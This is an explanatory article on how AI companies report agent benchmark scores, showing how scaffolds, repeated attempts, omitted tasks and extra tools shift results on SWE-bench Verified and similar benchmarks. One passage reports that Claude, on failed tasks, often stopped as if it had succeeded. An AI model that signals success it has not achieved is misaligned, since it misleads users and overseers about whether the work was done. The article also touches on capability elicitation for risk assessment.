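# How frontier AI labs report agent benchmark scores with their own scaffolds

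## What an agent benchmark measures, and what OpenAI said about scaffolds in 2024

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Older benchmarks tested a language model's answers to questions, while many newer ones test agents. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, by opening files, running commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. This software is called the scaffold. It includes the prompt that instructs the model, the tools the model can call, the loop that carries out each call and returns the result, and the limits on steps and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

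A language model on its own only turns text into text. It can write a command, but other software, called a scaffold, has to run it. An agent benchmark therefore scores the model and scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can move the score by many points with the same model. OpenAI explained this in August 2024 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a post that introduced a benchmark soon to become standard in model announcements.

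Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness", and use the same word for the program that runs a benchmark's tests on the finished work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the "agent harness (or scaffold)" from the "evaluation harness", and adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that practitioners still disagree about both words. Below, "scaffold" means the software around the model and "grading software" means the program that marks the work.

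*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) describes a typical scaffold for programming. At each step the model writes a short thought and one command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output. Its file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. Its search tool lists at most 50 results and prompts the model to narrow its query if there are more. Its edit command checks the syntax of every change and rejects any that would introduce errors. To save space, the scaffold shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each. When a run has cost four dollars, the scaffold ends it and submits any edits made so far.

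### One task, from issue to grade

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. Users report bugs and request features there in "issues", and developers answer with "pull requests" that contain the fix. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes 33 lines.

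The benchmark checks the patch with the developers' own tests, which the agent never sees. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the human fix and pass after it, so they check that the patch solves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has not broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

One of the tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reported that a Sphinx extension called napoleon did not format the heading "Other Parameters" properly when a certain setting was on. The report included the suspect code and examples that reproduced the problem. Jimenez and colleagues gave it to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such work, along with the full text of the files that the human fix had changed. The model received one prompt with 1,558 lines of context and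 replied with a single patch, without tools or a loop in which to revise it. It edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. The patch failed a hidden test that generates documentation with the setting off, so the task counted as unsolved, just as it would have with no patch. An agent that can run code could at least have tried its patch with the setting on and off before submitting it.

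The grading software runs without human help. It prepares an isolated environment for each task, applies the patch, runs the tests, decides whether the task is solved and adds up the results (SWE-bench, *Evaluation Harness Reference*). Early versions did not specify the environment tightly enough, so the same patch could pass on one machine and fail on another. In *CodeR*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) regraded other teams' published patches on their own system. The number of solved tasks fell from 79 to 74 for Aider, an open-source coding tool, and from 54 to 50 for SWE-agent with GPT-4. Their own scaffold, CodeR, went from 85 to 82. The models, scaffolds and patches had not changed. In June 2024 the SWE-bench team replaced the grading software with a version built with OpenAI. According to SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), the human fixes pass consistently on 2,289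 of the 2,294 tasks with the new version.

### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI became interested in SWE-bench because of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks whether its models are approaching dangerous capabilities. In 2024, a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. When OpenAI's staff tested SWE-bench, they found tasks that were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. Such tasks can make a test understate what a model can do, which could lead the company to miss a dangerous capability.

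OpenAI's main example comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function accepted an argument called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether he was missing something. An agent could reasonably make the argument work, but the hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning that matches a particular sentence word for word, including the version numbers. The developers chose that sentence in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible as posed.

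To find such cases, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 developers with Python experience check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task rated 2 or higher on either question, so one developer's objection was enough. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as vague and 61.1% as having unfair tests. Counting the other serious problems they reported, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It kept 500 of the remaining 540 or so, including as many as possible of those that would take a programmer more than an hour to fix and choosing the others at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 are in that harder group, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes to fix.

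OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but it still let some bad tasks through. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks are flawed, based mostly on tasks that none of the leading agents could solve. Tests can also be too lenient. *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests and found 169 wrong patches that had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests.

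The scores from that summer are now out of date. Anthropic noted in January 2026 that models had gone from 40% to over 80% on the benchmark in a year. The next month OpenAI stopped using it because of contamination, as its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The 2024 results are still useful for studying scaffolds, because several teams had run the same model in very different ones.

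### The same model in different scaffolds

OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an older and easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval-based scaffold to 28.3% with CodeR. Yang and colleagues reported two scores in between, and all four results used GPT-4 Turbo.

| Scaffold | What it does | Tasks solved, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Picks files that share words with the issue, then asks once for a patch | 8 (2.7%) |
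| Plain shell | Lets the model run ordinary Linux commands in a loop | 33 (11.0%) |
| SWE-agent | Adds its own commands for searching, viewing and editing files | 54 (18.0%) |
| CodeR | Divides the work among five roles, each with its own prompt and tools | 85 (28.3%) |

The 2.7% figure is low partly because retrieval often left the model without the code it needed. When Jimenez and colleagues allowed 27,000 tokens of retrieved files, in almost half the tasks the selection contained none of the files that needed changing. The model also had to write the patch itself in a strict format, and only about 30% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches on Lite could be applied to the code. An agent in a loop can search for the right file and edit it directly, leaving ordinary software to format the patch. Much of the gap between 2.7% and 18% may therefore have had little to do with whether GPT-4 could work out a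 fix.

Small design choices in the scaffold also affected scores. When Yang and colleagues removed SWE-agent's edit command, the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. Adding a search tool that showed results one at a time lowered the score from 15.7% to 12.0%, because the model tended to page through every result until it used up its budget or context window.

CodeR added more structure by dividing the work among five roles. A "manager" picks a plan, a "reproducer" writes a test that triggers the bug, a "fault localizer" looks for the code responsible, an "editor" changes it and a "verifier" runs tests on the result. On a sample of 50 tasks, Chen and colleagues solved 11 with this arrangement and 5 without it, which suggests that it helps, though the sample is small. CodeR also cost about three dollars per issue, against 13 cents for retrieval, so the range of scores from 2.7% to 28.3% reflects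 spending as well as design.

OpenAI tested a newer model, GPT-4o, on SWE-bench Verified with several open-source scaffolds. With the best one, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks (166 of 500), about double its score with the same scaffold on the original SWE-bench. Brand and Denain report 23% for GPT-4o with SWE-agent, about ten points lower.

The winning scaffold was Agentless. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) set out to show that the model does not need to choose its own actions. Their software takes it through a fixed sequence. The model first narrows down the location of the fault, from files to functions to lines. It then writes many candidate patches, along with tests meant to reproduce the bug. The software discards the candidates that do worst on the project's existing tests, prefers those that pass the new test, and submits the most common version among the rest. In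 the October 2024 edition of the paper, the model writes 40 candidates per task, so a score that allows one submission per task can depend on dozens of drafts. OpenAI's August run may have used earlier defaults.

OpenAI said in a footnote that it had run a single seed, meaning one run with one set of random choices, and had used each scaffold's default or closest-documented settings. Its results might therefore differ from those on the official leaderboard. The single run probably matters less than the settings. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on Lite, the overall score varied little, although the tasks it solved changed considerably from run to run. The default settings are not neutral, because Xia and colleagues developed Agentless with the same version of GPT-4o that OpenAI tested, while Yang and colleagues designed SWE-agent around GPT-4 Turbo. Some of Agentless's lead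 may come from a better fit with the model.

### Two reasons to want a score

In a passage on catastrophic risk, OpenAI concluded from the range of GPT-4 scores that a risk assessment has to consider scaffolds built by other people. Once a model is available, they can build better scaffolds for it, and it may then do things it could not do when the company tested it. OpenAI also concluded that testing should take place before, during and after training.

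Yang and colleagues published their 18.0% with GPT-4 Turbo in May 2024, and Chen and colleagues published 28.3% with the same model in June, so the May figure was not the limit of what the model could do on these tasks. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, likewise has developers try multiple scaffolds to avoid underestimating a model. In the 2025 revision of its own framework, OpenAI called any one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such tests are meant to find an upper bound. The objection is fair, and trying more scaffolds only partly answers it, because someone may still get more out of a model than the best score so far shows it can do.

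When someone is choosing between two models and one ran in a better scaffold, its lead may come from the scaffold. Running both in the same scaffold removes that difference, but the choice of scaffold can then decide which model wins. On the full SWE-bench, with both models using retrieval, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 3.8% of the tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3%. With both in SWE-agent, the order reversed, with GPT-4 Turbo at 12.5% and Claude 3 Opus at 10.5%. SWE-agent's designers had developed its commands using GPT-4 Turbo, and they might have chosen different ones if they had started with Claude. Brand and Denain had a more basic problem with their common scaffold, because some models often failed to call its tools and so failed the task.

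A fair comparison can mean identical conditions or a scaffold tuned with equal care for each model. Identical conditions are easier to check. Equal tuning is closer to how people use the models, but it takes more work, and outsiders have trouble judging whether the care was equal. The maintainers of SWE-bench now keep one leaderboard for any system a team submits and another on which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold. They make general fixes to that scaffold and clarify its prompt, but do not tune it to raise scores.

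## Anthropic's two-tool scaffold and the same models in other scaffolds

In August 2024 OpenAI tested its model in scaffolds that other people had written. Two months later Anthropic built its own for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at the end of October it published a post describing the scaffold and reporting the model's score on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic started from SWE-agent's code and tried to leave as much control as possible to the model. Unlike Agentless, the scaffold had no fixed stages. It consisted of a prompt, two tools and a loop that kept calling the model until the model stopped or the text exceeded 200,000 tokens, the most Claude could take in at once.

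Ganhotra reprints the short prompt in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. It contains the location of the code, the text of the issue, and an instruction to make minimal changes to non-test files. It then lists five suggested steps: explore the project, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source, rerun the script, and think about edge cases. The software doesn't enforce these steps. The prompt ends with a note that the model's thinking can be very long, a kind of encouragement Anthropic recommends to users who don't mind paying for the tokens.

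The first tool, Bash, runs commands in a Linux shell. Its only argument is the command, but it comes with a longer description for the model to read. According to the description, there is no internet access, although the model can install common packages from a local mirror. The shell keeps its state between calls, and the model should avoid commands with very large outputs and run slow ones in the background. The description also includes the command for viewing lines 10 to 25 of a file.

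The Edit tool lets the model view, create and change files. Anthropic tried several ways for the model to specify a change and found string replacement the most reliable. The model supplies a piece of text from the file and its replacement, and the scaffold makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once. If it occurs more than once, the intended location is ambiguous, and if it does not occur at all, the model has probably reproduced the text incorrectly. In both cases the scaffold returns an error message and the model can try again. Editing by line number lacks this safeguard, because an earlier edit may have moved the code, leaving the old line numbers pointing to the wrong lines.

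Anthropic also noticed that models got file paths wrong after moving out of the project's main directory. A relative path such as "utils/io.py" can point to the wrong file, or to none, once the current directory changes. The Edit tool therefore accepts only absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and work from any directory.

Anthropic arrived at these details by testing the tools on many kinds of agent task, looking for ways a model might misunderstand them, and rewriting the descriptions to prevent those mistakes. It argued that developers should give much more attention to tool interfaces for models, as they already do to interfaces for people. The scaffold's structure was minimal, but Anthropic had tuned it carefully and, by its own account, optimized it for this particular model.

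### The 49% score

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of the tasks, or 245 of 500. The previous best score, 45%, came from a different system, so the four-point lead could come from the model, the scaffold or both. Anthropic's post also has a chart comparing several Claude models, all in the same new scaffold. The newest model may still have had some advantage, since Anthropic designed the scaffold for it.

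The four-point lead could also be partly luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges researchers to report how precise their scores are. If the tasks are a random sample of those the benchmark could have included, a score of p on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.2 percentage points for 49% on 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference between 49% and 45% is about 3.2 points if the two results are independent, so chance alone would often produce a lead almost as large. The improvement over Anthropic's earlier model is much clearer. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, quotes the company's announcement that the upgrade raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 33.4% to 49.0%, a gain of about five standard errors.

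Anthropic published the prompt, the specifications of both tools and excerpts from one run. In that run, the model looked through the project, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the source code and ran the script again. It submitted its patch after 12 steps, and the patch passed the hidden tests. Many other successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens. In some failed runs, the model kept trying until it ran out of context.

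Anthropic also reports in the post that some tasks failed because of faults in the test environment, although the model had behaved correctly. In others, the model solved the problem in a way that the hidden tests did not accept, and it often stopped as if it had succeeded. Anthropic had also not given the model a way to view image files, which made bugs in the plotting library Matplotlib especially hard to fix. These problems suggest that the model could have scored above 49%, and Anthropic expected other developers to beat that score soon.

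### OpenHands with the same model

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, beat Anthropic's scaffold within days. *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024) reported a score of 53% with the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By late December, OpenHands was third on the official leaderboard and Anthropic's entry was ninth. Neubig and Wang credited the new model, a switch to function calling (a structured format for requesting tools) and fixes that made it easier for the agent to move between directories.

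When Ganhotra compared the two entries, he found that OpenHands had taken much of its scaffold from Anthropic. It used nearly the same prompt and the same Edit tool, including the tool's description and code. It had its own description of the Bash tool and added a system message, which gives the model standing instructions before the prompt. One line of its prompt, unlike Anthropic's, gave the wrong location for the project, and the logs show Claude looking for a directory that did not exist.

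Despite these similarities, the two entries solved rather different tasks.

| | Tasks, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Solved by both | 205 |
| Solved only by OpenHands | 60 |
| Solved only by Anthropic's entry | 40 |
| Solved by neither | 195 |

Ganhotra was surprised that such small differences in the scaffold could have this effect, and suggested that repeated runs of a single system might differ just as much. Xingyao Wang of OpenHands replied that they usually do, even with the same code, the same tasks and the model's temperature at zero, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness. Random variation therefore probably explains some of the 100 tasks that only one entry solved. If the two systems were equally good, those tasks would split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about 6% of the time. OpenHands may well have had the better scaffold, but one run of each system is not enough to be sure.

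AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in an MIT database, has since listed 53% as the score of the model itself on SWE-bench Verified, which matches the OpenHands result rather than Anthropic's own. In March 2025 Anthropic released a text editor tool for developers that, like the one in its scaffold, works by exact string replacement, as Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic API*.

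### Princeton's comparisons

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project, runs agents independently of the companies that make the models. It lists the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 38% on the full 500-task SWE-bench Verified, 11 points below Anthropic's figure. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but lower token use may explain some of it. HAL's single run cost $67.09, or about 13 cents per task, which buys fewer than 45,000 tokens at Claude's standard price of $3 per million input tokens. Many of Anthropic's successful runs used more than twice that many, so HAL's agent probably used far fewer tokens per task.

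HAL's later results show the effect of the scaffold more directly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random selection of 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The scaffolds were SWE-agent and HAL's own "generalist" agent, which has the same basic setup for every benchmark. The generalist agent has web search, a browser, a Python interpreter, a shell, file tools and a way to ask questions about images. It makes a new plan every four steps and stops after 200.

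| Model | SWE-agent: solved (cost) | HAL generalist: solved (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 54% ($389) | 24% ($73) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 54% ($1,600) | 46% ($400) |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46% ($163) | 12% ($58) |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% ($259) | 6% ($87) |
| o3, medium reasoning | 46% ($483) | 0% ($586) |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0% ($4) | 6% ($147) |

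Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 27 of the 50 tasks (54%) with SWE-agent and 12 (24%) with the generalist agent. With so few tasks, the standard errors are large, at about 7 points for the first score and 6 for the second. The 30-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 48 points. The scaffold almost certainly made a difference, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

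SWE-agent also cost about five times as much as the generalist agent, $388.88 against $72.98. The true ratio is smaller, because HAL did not count the discount SWE-agent gets for reusing stored text. Still, the generalist agent may have done worse partly because it used fewer tokens. Lower spending does not explain o3's result, since o3 cost more in the generalist agent than in SWE-agent and solved nothing. Because o3 fixed 23 of 50 bugs in SWE-agent, its failures in the generalist agent probably came from how it worked with the tools or the required format. DeepSeek R1 had trouble with SWE-agent instead. Its whole run there cost four dollars, which suggests that most attempts ended early.

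HAL ran most combinations only once because of the expense. The leaderboard's page for these tests, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, now averages two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning in SWE-agent. One run scored 54% and the other 68%, a difference of seven tasks. Gaps of about ten points in the table could therefore easily be chance.

SWE-agent scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made on these tasks. They conclude that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually do better than general ones. But in their results on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning scored 64.2% in the generalist agent and 35.8% in Open Deep Research, a scaffold made for research questions. That gap is much too large to be explained by sampling error on 165 questions.

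The order of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reversed between scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, as the order of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did on SWE-bench. Kapoor and colleagues used two web-browsing scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use. GPT-5 scored 42.3% in SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7%, but in Browser-Use Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 32.0%. Claude models generally did better in Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

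A lab's own scaffold does not always suit its models best. On CORE-Bench Hard, agents must reproduce the results of 45 scientific papers from their code. In CORE-Agent, the scaffold that the benchmark's creators wrote, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 28.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 51.1%. In Anthropic's own coding product, Sonnet 4 rose to 46.7% and Opus 4.1 fell to 42.2%, according to the *Claude Code* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website reports that Claude Code "drastically outperforms" CORE-Agent with the later Claude Opus 4.5. After the HAL team corrected some grading errors by hand, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code reached 95.5%, and HAL declared the benchmark solved.

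### Newer models on the same benchmark

By 2025 many teams had built scaffolds that worked well on SWE-bench Verified. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, studied 133 entries on its leaderboard and found ten that used only Claude 4 Sonnet. Their median score was 71% and the best was 76.8%. Teams chose to submit these results, so the scores are little evidence of how the model performs in a scaffold that suits it poorly.

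The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes a more controlled test. The Qwen team ran rival models in three public scaffolds with a limit of 300 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2% in SWE-agent, 79.0% in OpenHands and 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a shell. Those differences are within sampling error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores varied more, at 76.0%, 74.6% and 68.4% respectively. Opus leads Sonnet by about two points in SWE-agent and by more than nine in mini-SWE-agent.

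The scaffold mattered more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks on which both models had more room to improve. Sonnet 4.5 scored 51.7% in Terminus 2, a scaffold made for the benchmark, 41.6% in Claude Code and 37.1% in Qwen Code, Alibaba's counterpart to Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scored between 51.7% and 58.4% in the same scaffolds. Here too, both models did worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, than in a scaffold from outside the company.

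## The footnotes of 2025: repeated attempts, omitted tasks and in-house tools

Anthropic explained its 2024 scaffold in a separate post, but in 2025 companies usually put such explanations in the footnotes and appendices of their model announcements. A reader who looked only at the headline score could easily miss that the company had made several attempts at each task, left some tasks out, or given the model extra tools and instructions.

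### Several attempts at each task

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported two SWE-bench Verified scores for each. According to the appendix of *Introducing Claude 4*, Opus scored 72.5% and Sonnet 72.7% with the same two tools as in 2024. They scored 79.4% and 80.2% with a "high compute" method that uses parallel test-time compute, which means running several attempts at each task and submitting one.

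The method begins with several separate attempts at the issue, each producing a patch. Software then runs the project's existing tests on every patch and discards any that break something that used to work, much as Agentless does. An internal Anthropic model scores the remaining patches and picks the best one to submit. The grading software runs the hidden tests only after this choice, and Anthropic says it used no information from them when choosing.

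A patch that breaks the existing tests would probably fail the hidden PASS_TO_PASS tests too, so discarding it is unlikely to lose a correct solution. But the existing tests can't show whether a patch fixes the reported bug, so the procedure relies on the scoring model for that. The whole procedure added 6.9 points for Opus and 7.5 for Sonnet, removing about a quarter of each model's failures.

A system's gain from repeated attempts depends on its coverage (the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves) and on how well it selects among the attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^k, or 97% for ten attempts. If the system submits one of the ten attempts at random, its chance of success is still 30%. Perfect selection would raise it to 97%, so coverage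 is the upper limit for any selection method.

In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) measured both on SWE-bench Verified, using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model attempted each task ten times. Each time, it wrote a test meant to reproduce the bug, then a patch, and revised both after seeing the results of running them. To choose among the ten patches, the software ran all the model's tests on every patch and kept the three that passed the most. Claude then wrote more tests to distinguish these three and picked one.

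| How the system chooses among ten patches | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.8% |
| With the model's own tests, then a choice by the model | 57.4% |
| Perfectly (coverage) | 69.8% |

Selection therefore captured about half of the possible gain. Anthropic had reported 49% for the same model with its two-tool scaffold, so an average CodeMonkeys attempt was no better than one of Anthropic's. The higher final score came from making ten attempts and selecting among them. Ehrlich and colleagues also applied their selection method to a pool that included patches from the leaderboard's top four entries. The best of those entries had scored 62.8%, and selecting from the pool raised the score to 66.2% without any new attempts.

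Running CodeMonkeys on all 500 tasks cost about $2,300, or $4.60 per task. Most of that went on writing the patches, and only about 6% went on the final selection. A single attempt cost about 13 cents in the Princeton project's test of the same model.

Anthropic didn't publish the coverage or the number of attempts behind its higher Claude 4 scores. Outsiders therefore can't estimate what the scores cost, or tell whether they depended more on many attempts or on a good scoring model. Anthropic had used a similar method for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* gives the number of responses as 256 for two sets of science and mathematics questions, but only as "many" for SWE-bench Verified.

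On the day Claude 4 launched, the commentator swyx complained in a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced by the site frontpage, that the 72.5% score was "Best of N, with no transparency on size of N". He was right that Anthropic had not disclosed the number of attempts, but his complaint was about the wrong score, because Anthropic's appendix ties the method only to 79.4% and 80.2%. The arithmetic also suggests that 72.5% is an average of single attempts. One run on 500 tasks can only give a multiple of 0.2%, so 72.5% has to be an average over more than one run, while 79.4% and 80.2% could each come from one.

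Some people think the higher scores should count in full, because a benchmark measures capability and not cost. They point out that before 2025 nobody could have reached such scores at any price. This argument is good for judging how far AI has advanced or what harm a model could do, since a determined user can also pay for many attempts. It is weaker for choosing between two models, because a score from many attempts and a score from one differ in spending as well as ability. Anthropic's customers could repeat attempts, but they did not have its internal scoring model.

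*#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified* (2025), from the coding company Augment Code, describes an agent that scored 65.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote several candidate patches for each task, and OpenAI's o1 picked the solution that most of them agreed on. The company's engineers put the gain from such methods at 3% to 8% and attributed it to the agent's instability, since any two runs gave different results on more than 50 tasks. They did not develop the approach further because customers could not realistically pay for it at the prices of the time.

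### Tasks left out

Several companies also reported scores on fewer than 500 tasks. The chart captions in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* refer readers to an appendix on scaffolding, which is reprinted in Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red*. Anthropic explains there that 11 of the 500 tasks did not work on its own computers. Even the human developers' fixes failed the tests, so no model could have passed. Anthropic listed the 11 tasks and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.7% of the other 489 with a single attempt at each, and 70.3% with several attempts and a scoring model.

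We can calculate how much such an omission could change a score. Suppose the full benchmark has N tasks and a model solves a share s of the n tasks that the company ran, or sn tasks. Its full score would be sn/N if it failed all the omitted tasks, and sn/N + (N − n)/N if it solved them all. The true score lies between these two values, which differ by the share of tasks omitted.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.7% of 489 tasks in single attempts, or about 311.5 tasks averaged over more than one run. That is 62.3% of the full 500. The 11 missing tasks could add at most 2.2 points, so the full score lies between 62.3% and 64.5%. Anthropic reported 62.3% as its main single-attempt result, counting the 11 tasks as failures to match the official leaderboard. But it reported the higher score from repeated attempts, 70.3%, only for the 489 tasks. Comparing 62.3% with 70.3% suggests that repeated attempts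 added 8 points, but on the same tasks they added 6.6.

Anthropic went back to using all 500 tasks for Claude 4 and noted in the appendix that OpenAI's scores covered only 477. Depending on the results of the other 23 tasks, OpenAI's score on the full set could fall anywhere in a 4.6-point range. OpenAI was still using 477 tasks in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 with a score of 74.9%.

| Model | Reported score | Tasks run | Possible score on all 500 |
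|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single attempts | 63.7% | 489 | 62.3% to 64.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several attempts | 70.3% | 489 | 68.8% to 71.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 69.1% | 477 | 65.9% to 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 | 71.5% to 76.1% |

The GPT-5 score attracted attention because it was just above the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, OpenAI corrected the height of a bar in its SWE-bench chart and added a note about the 477 tasks. PC Gamer quotes an X user who compared the two scores on August 11 and asked where the 23 missing problems were.

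OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists all 23 omitted tasks and explains that their solutions did not reliably pass on OpenAI's infrastructure. The omission could still affect the comparison with Opus 4.1, whose 74.5% falls within the range of scores GPT-5 could have had on all 500 tasks. To match it, GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23, or two-thirds. It solved a higher share of the other tasks, so it might well have done so. In any case, a lead of 0.4 points amounts to two tasks in 500, which is far too small to show that one model is better.

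The omission matters more when scores are close. OpenAI's earlier model o3 could not have scored above 70.5% on the full benchmark, even if it had solved every missing task. Both Claude 4 models would still have scored higher with single attempts.

Both companies left out tasks on which the known solution failed. That rule doesn't depend on how the model performs, so neither company seems to have picked the tasks to flatter its model. Only four tasks appear on both lists, which suggests that the faults lay mostly in each company's own setup. Nearly all the human fixes on the original SWE-bench had passed with the official grading software of June 2024.

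Independent testers have had the same trouble. The research group Epoch AI says on its SWE-bench page that it leaves out 16 tasks and that this practice is fairly common among AI developers. It omits them because some tests need internet access and some project versions don't work with the other software the task specifies. If the missing tasks are about as hard as the others, leaving them out barely changes the score. If GPT-5 had solved only half of the 23 tasks omitted from its test, its full score would have been 73.8%, about one point below the published figure.

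### Tools and instructions

The single-attempt scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models came from slightly different scaffolds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had added a "planning tool" to the shell and the editor. According to Notebookcheck's reprint of the appendix, the tool let the model write down its thoughts while it worked, separately from its usual thinking mode. Anthropic dropped the tool for Claude 4. This change may account for part of the improvement between the two generations, although removing a tool could just as well have lowered the score.

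Anthropic had published full specifications of the shell and the editor in 2024, but not of the planning tool. When Augment Code built its agent from Anthropic's description, its engineers had to work out what the planning tool did. They settled on "sequential thinking", a tool Anthropic had made available to developers, in which the model writes a numbered series of thoughts. They prompted Claude to plan for at least five thoughts, consider five to seven possible causes of the bug and narrow them down to one or two. They found the tool important because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in thinking mode did not help on these tasks.

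Their 65.4% is higher than Anthropic's 62.3%, but it includes the gain from choosing among several patches. If that gain was between 3 and 8 percentage points, the agent alone would have scored between about 57% and 62%. The substitute tool may have matched the original well, or it may have lowered the score by a few points.

Augment Code's other experiments mostly failed to raise the score. Changing the shell and editing tools made no difference, nor did adding code search tools. A second agent that repaired broken tests fixed some patches and spoiled others. The engineers concluded that scores on SWE-bench Verified depend largely on the model, and that better prompts help only up to a point. This is consistent with the larger scaffold effects in other tests, because Augment Code started from a scaffold that already worked well with Claude. A scaffold may have little left to improve once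 the model can find files, edit them and run tests without trouble.

Anthropic also changed the conditions on TAU-bench, which tests agents on customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent has to follow a written policy, talk to a customer and use tools, for example to change a booking. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic added instructions to the airline policy that encouraged the model to write down its thoughts with a planning tool. For Claude 4, it added instructions to both the airline and shop policies that encouraged the model to reason in writing between actions.

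Writing down thoughts uses up steps, so for both generations Anthropic raised the limit from 30 steps to 100. It reported that most attempts finished in under 30 steps and that only one went beyond 50. That sentence is identical in both appendices, so Anthropic may have copied it from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet appendix without counting again. Under the old limit, any attempt that needed more than 30 steps would have failed. Anthropic did not publish how many such attempts succeeded, or what the models scored without the added instructions, so readers cannot work out how much either change affected the scores. A developer who runs Claude with the original policy and limit may get a lower score.

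The Claude 4 appendix gives much less detail about the original Terminal-Bench. Anthropic reported 43.2% for Opus 4 and listed only one condition there, that the model ran without extended thinking. The scaffold could affect the score considerably, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

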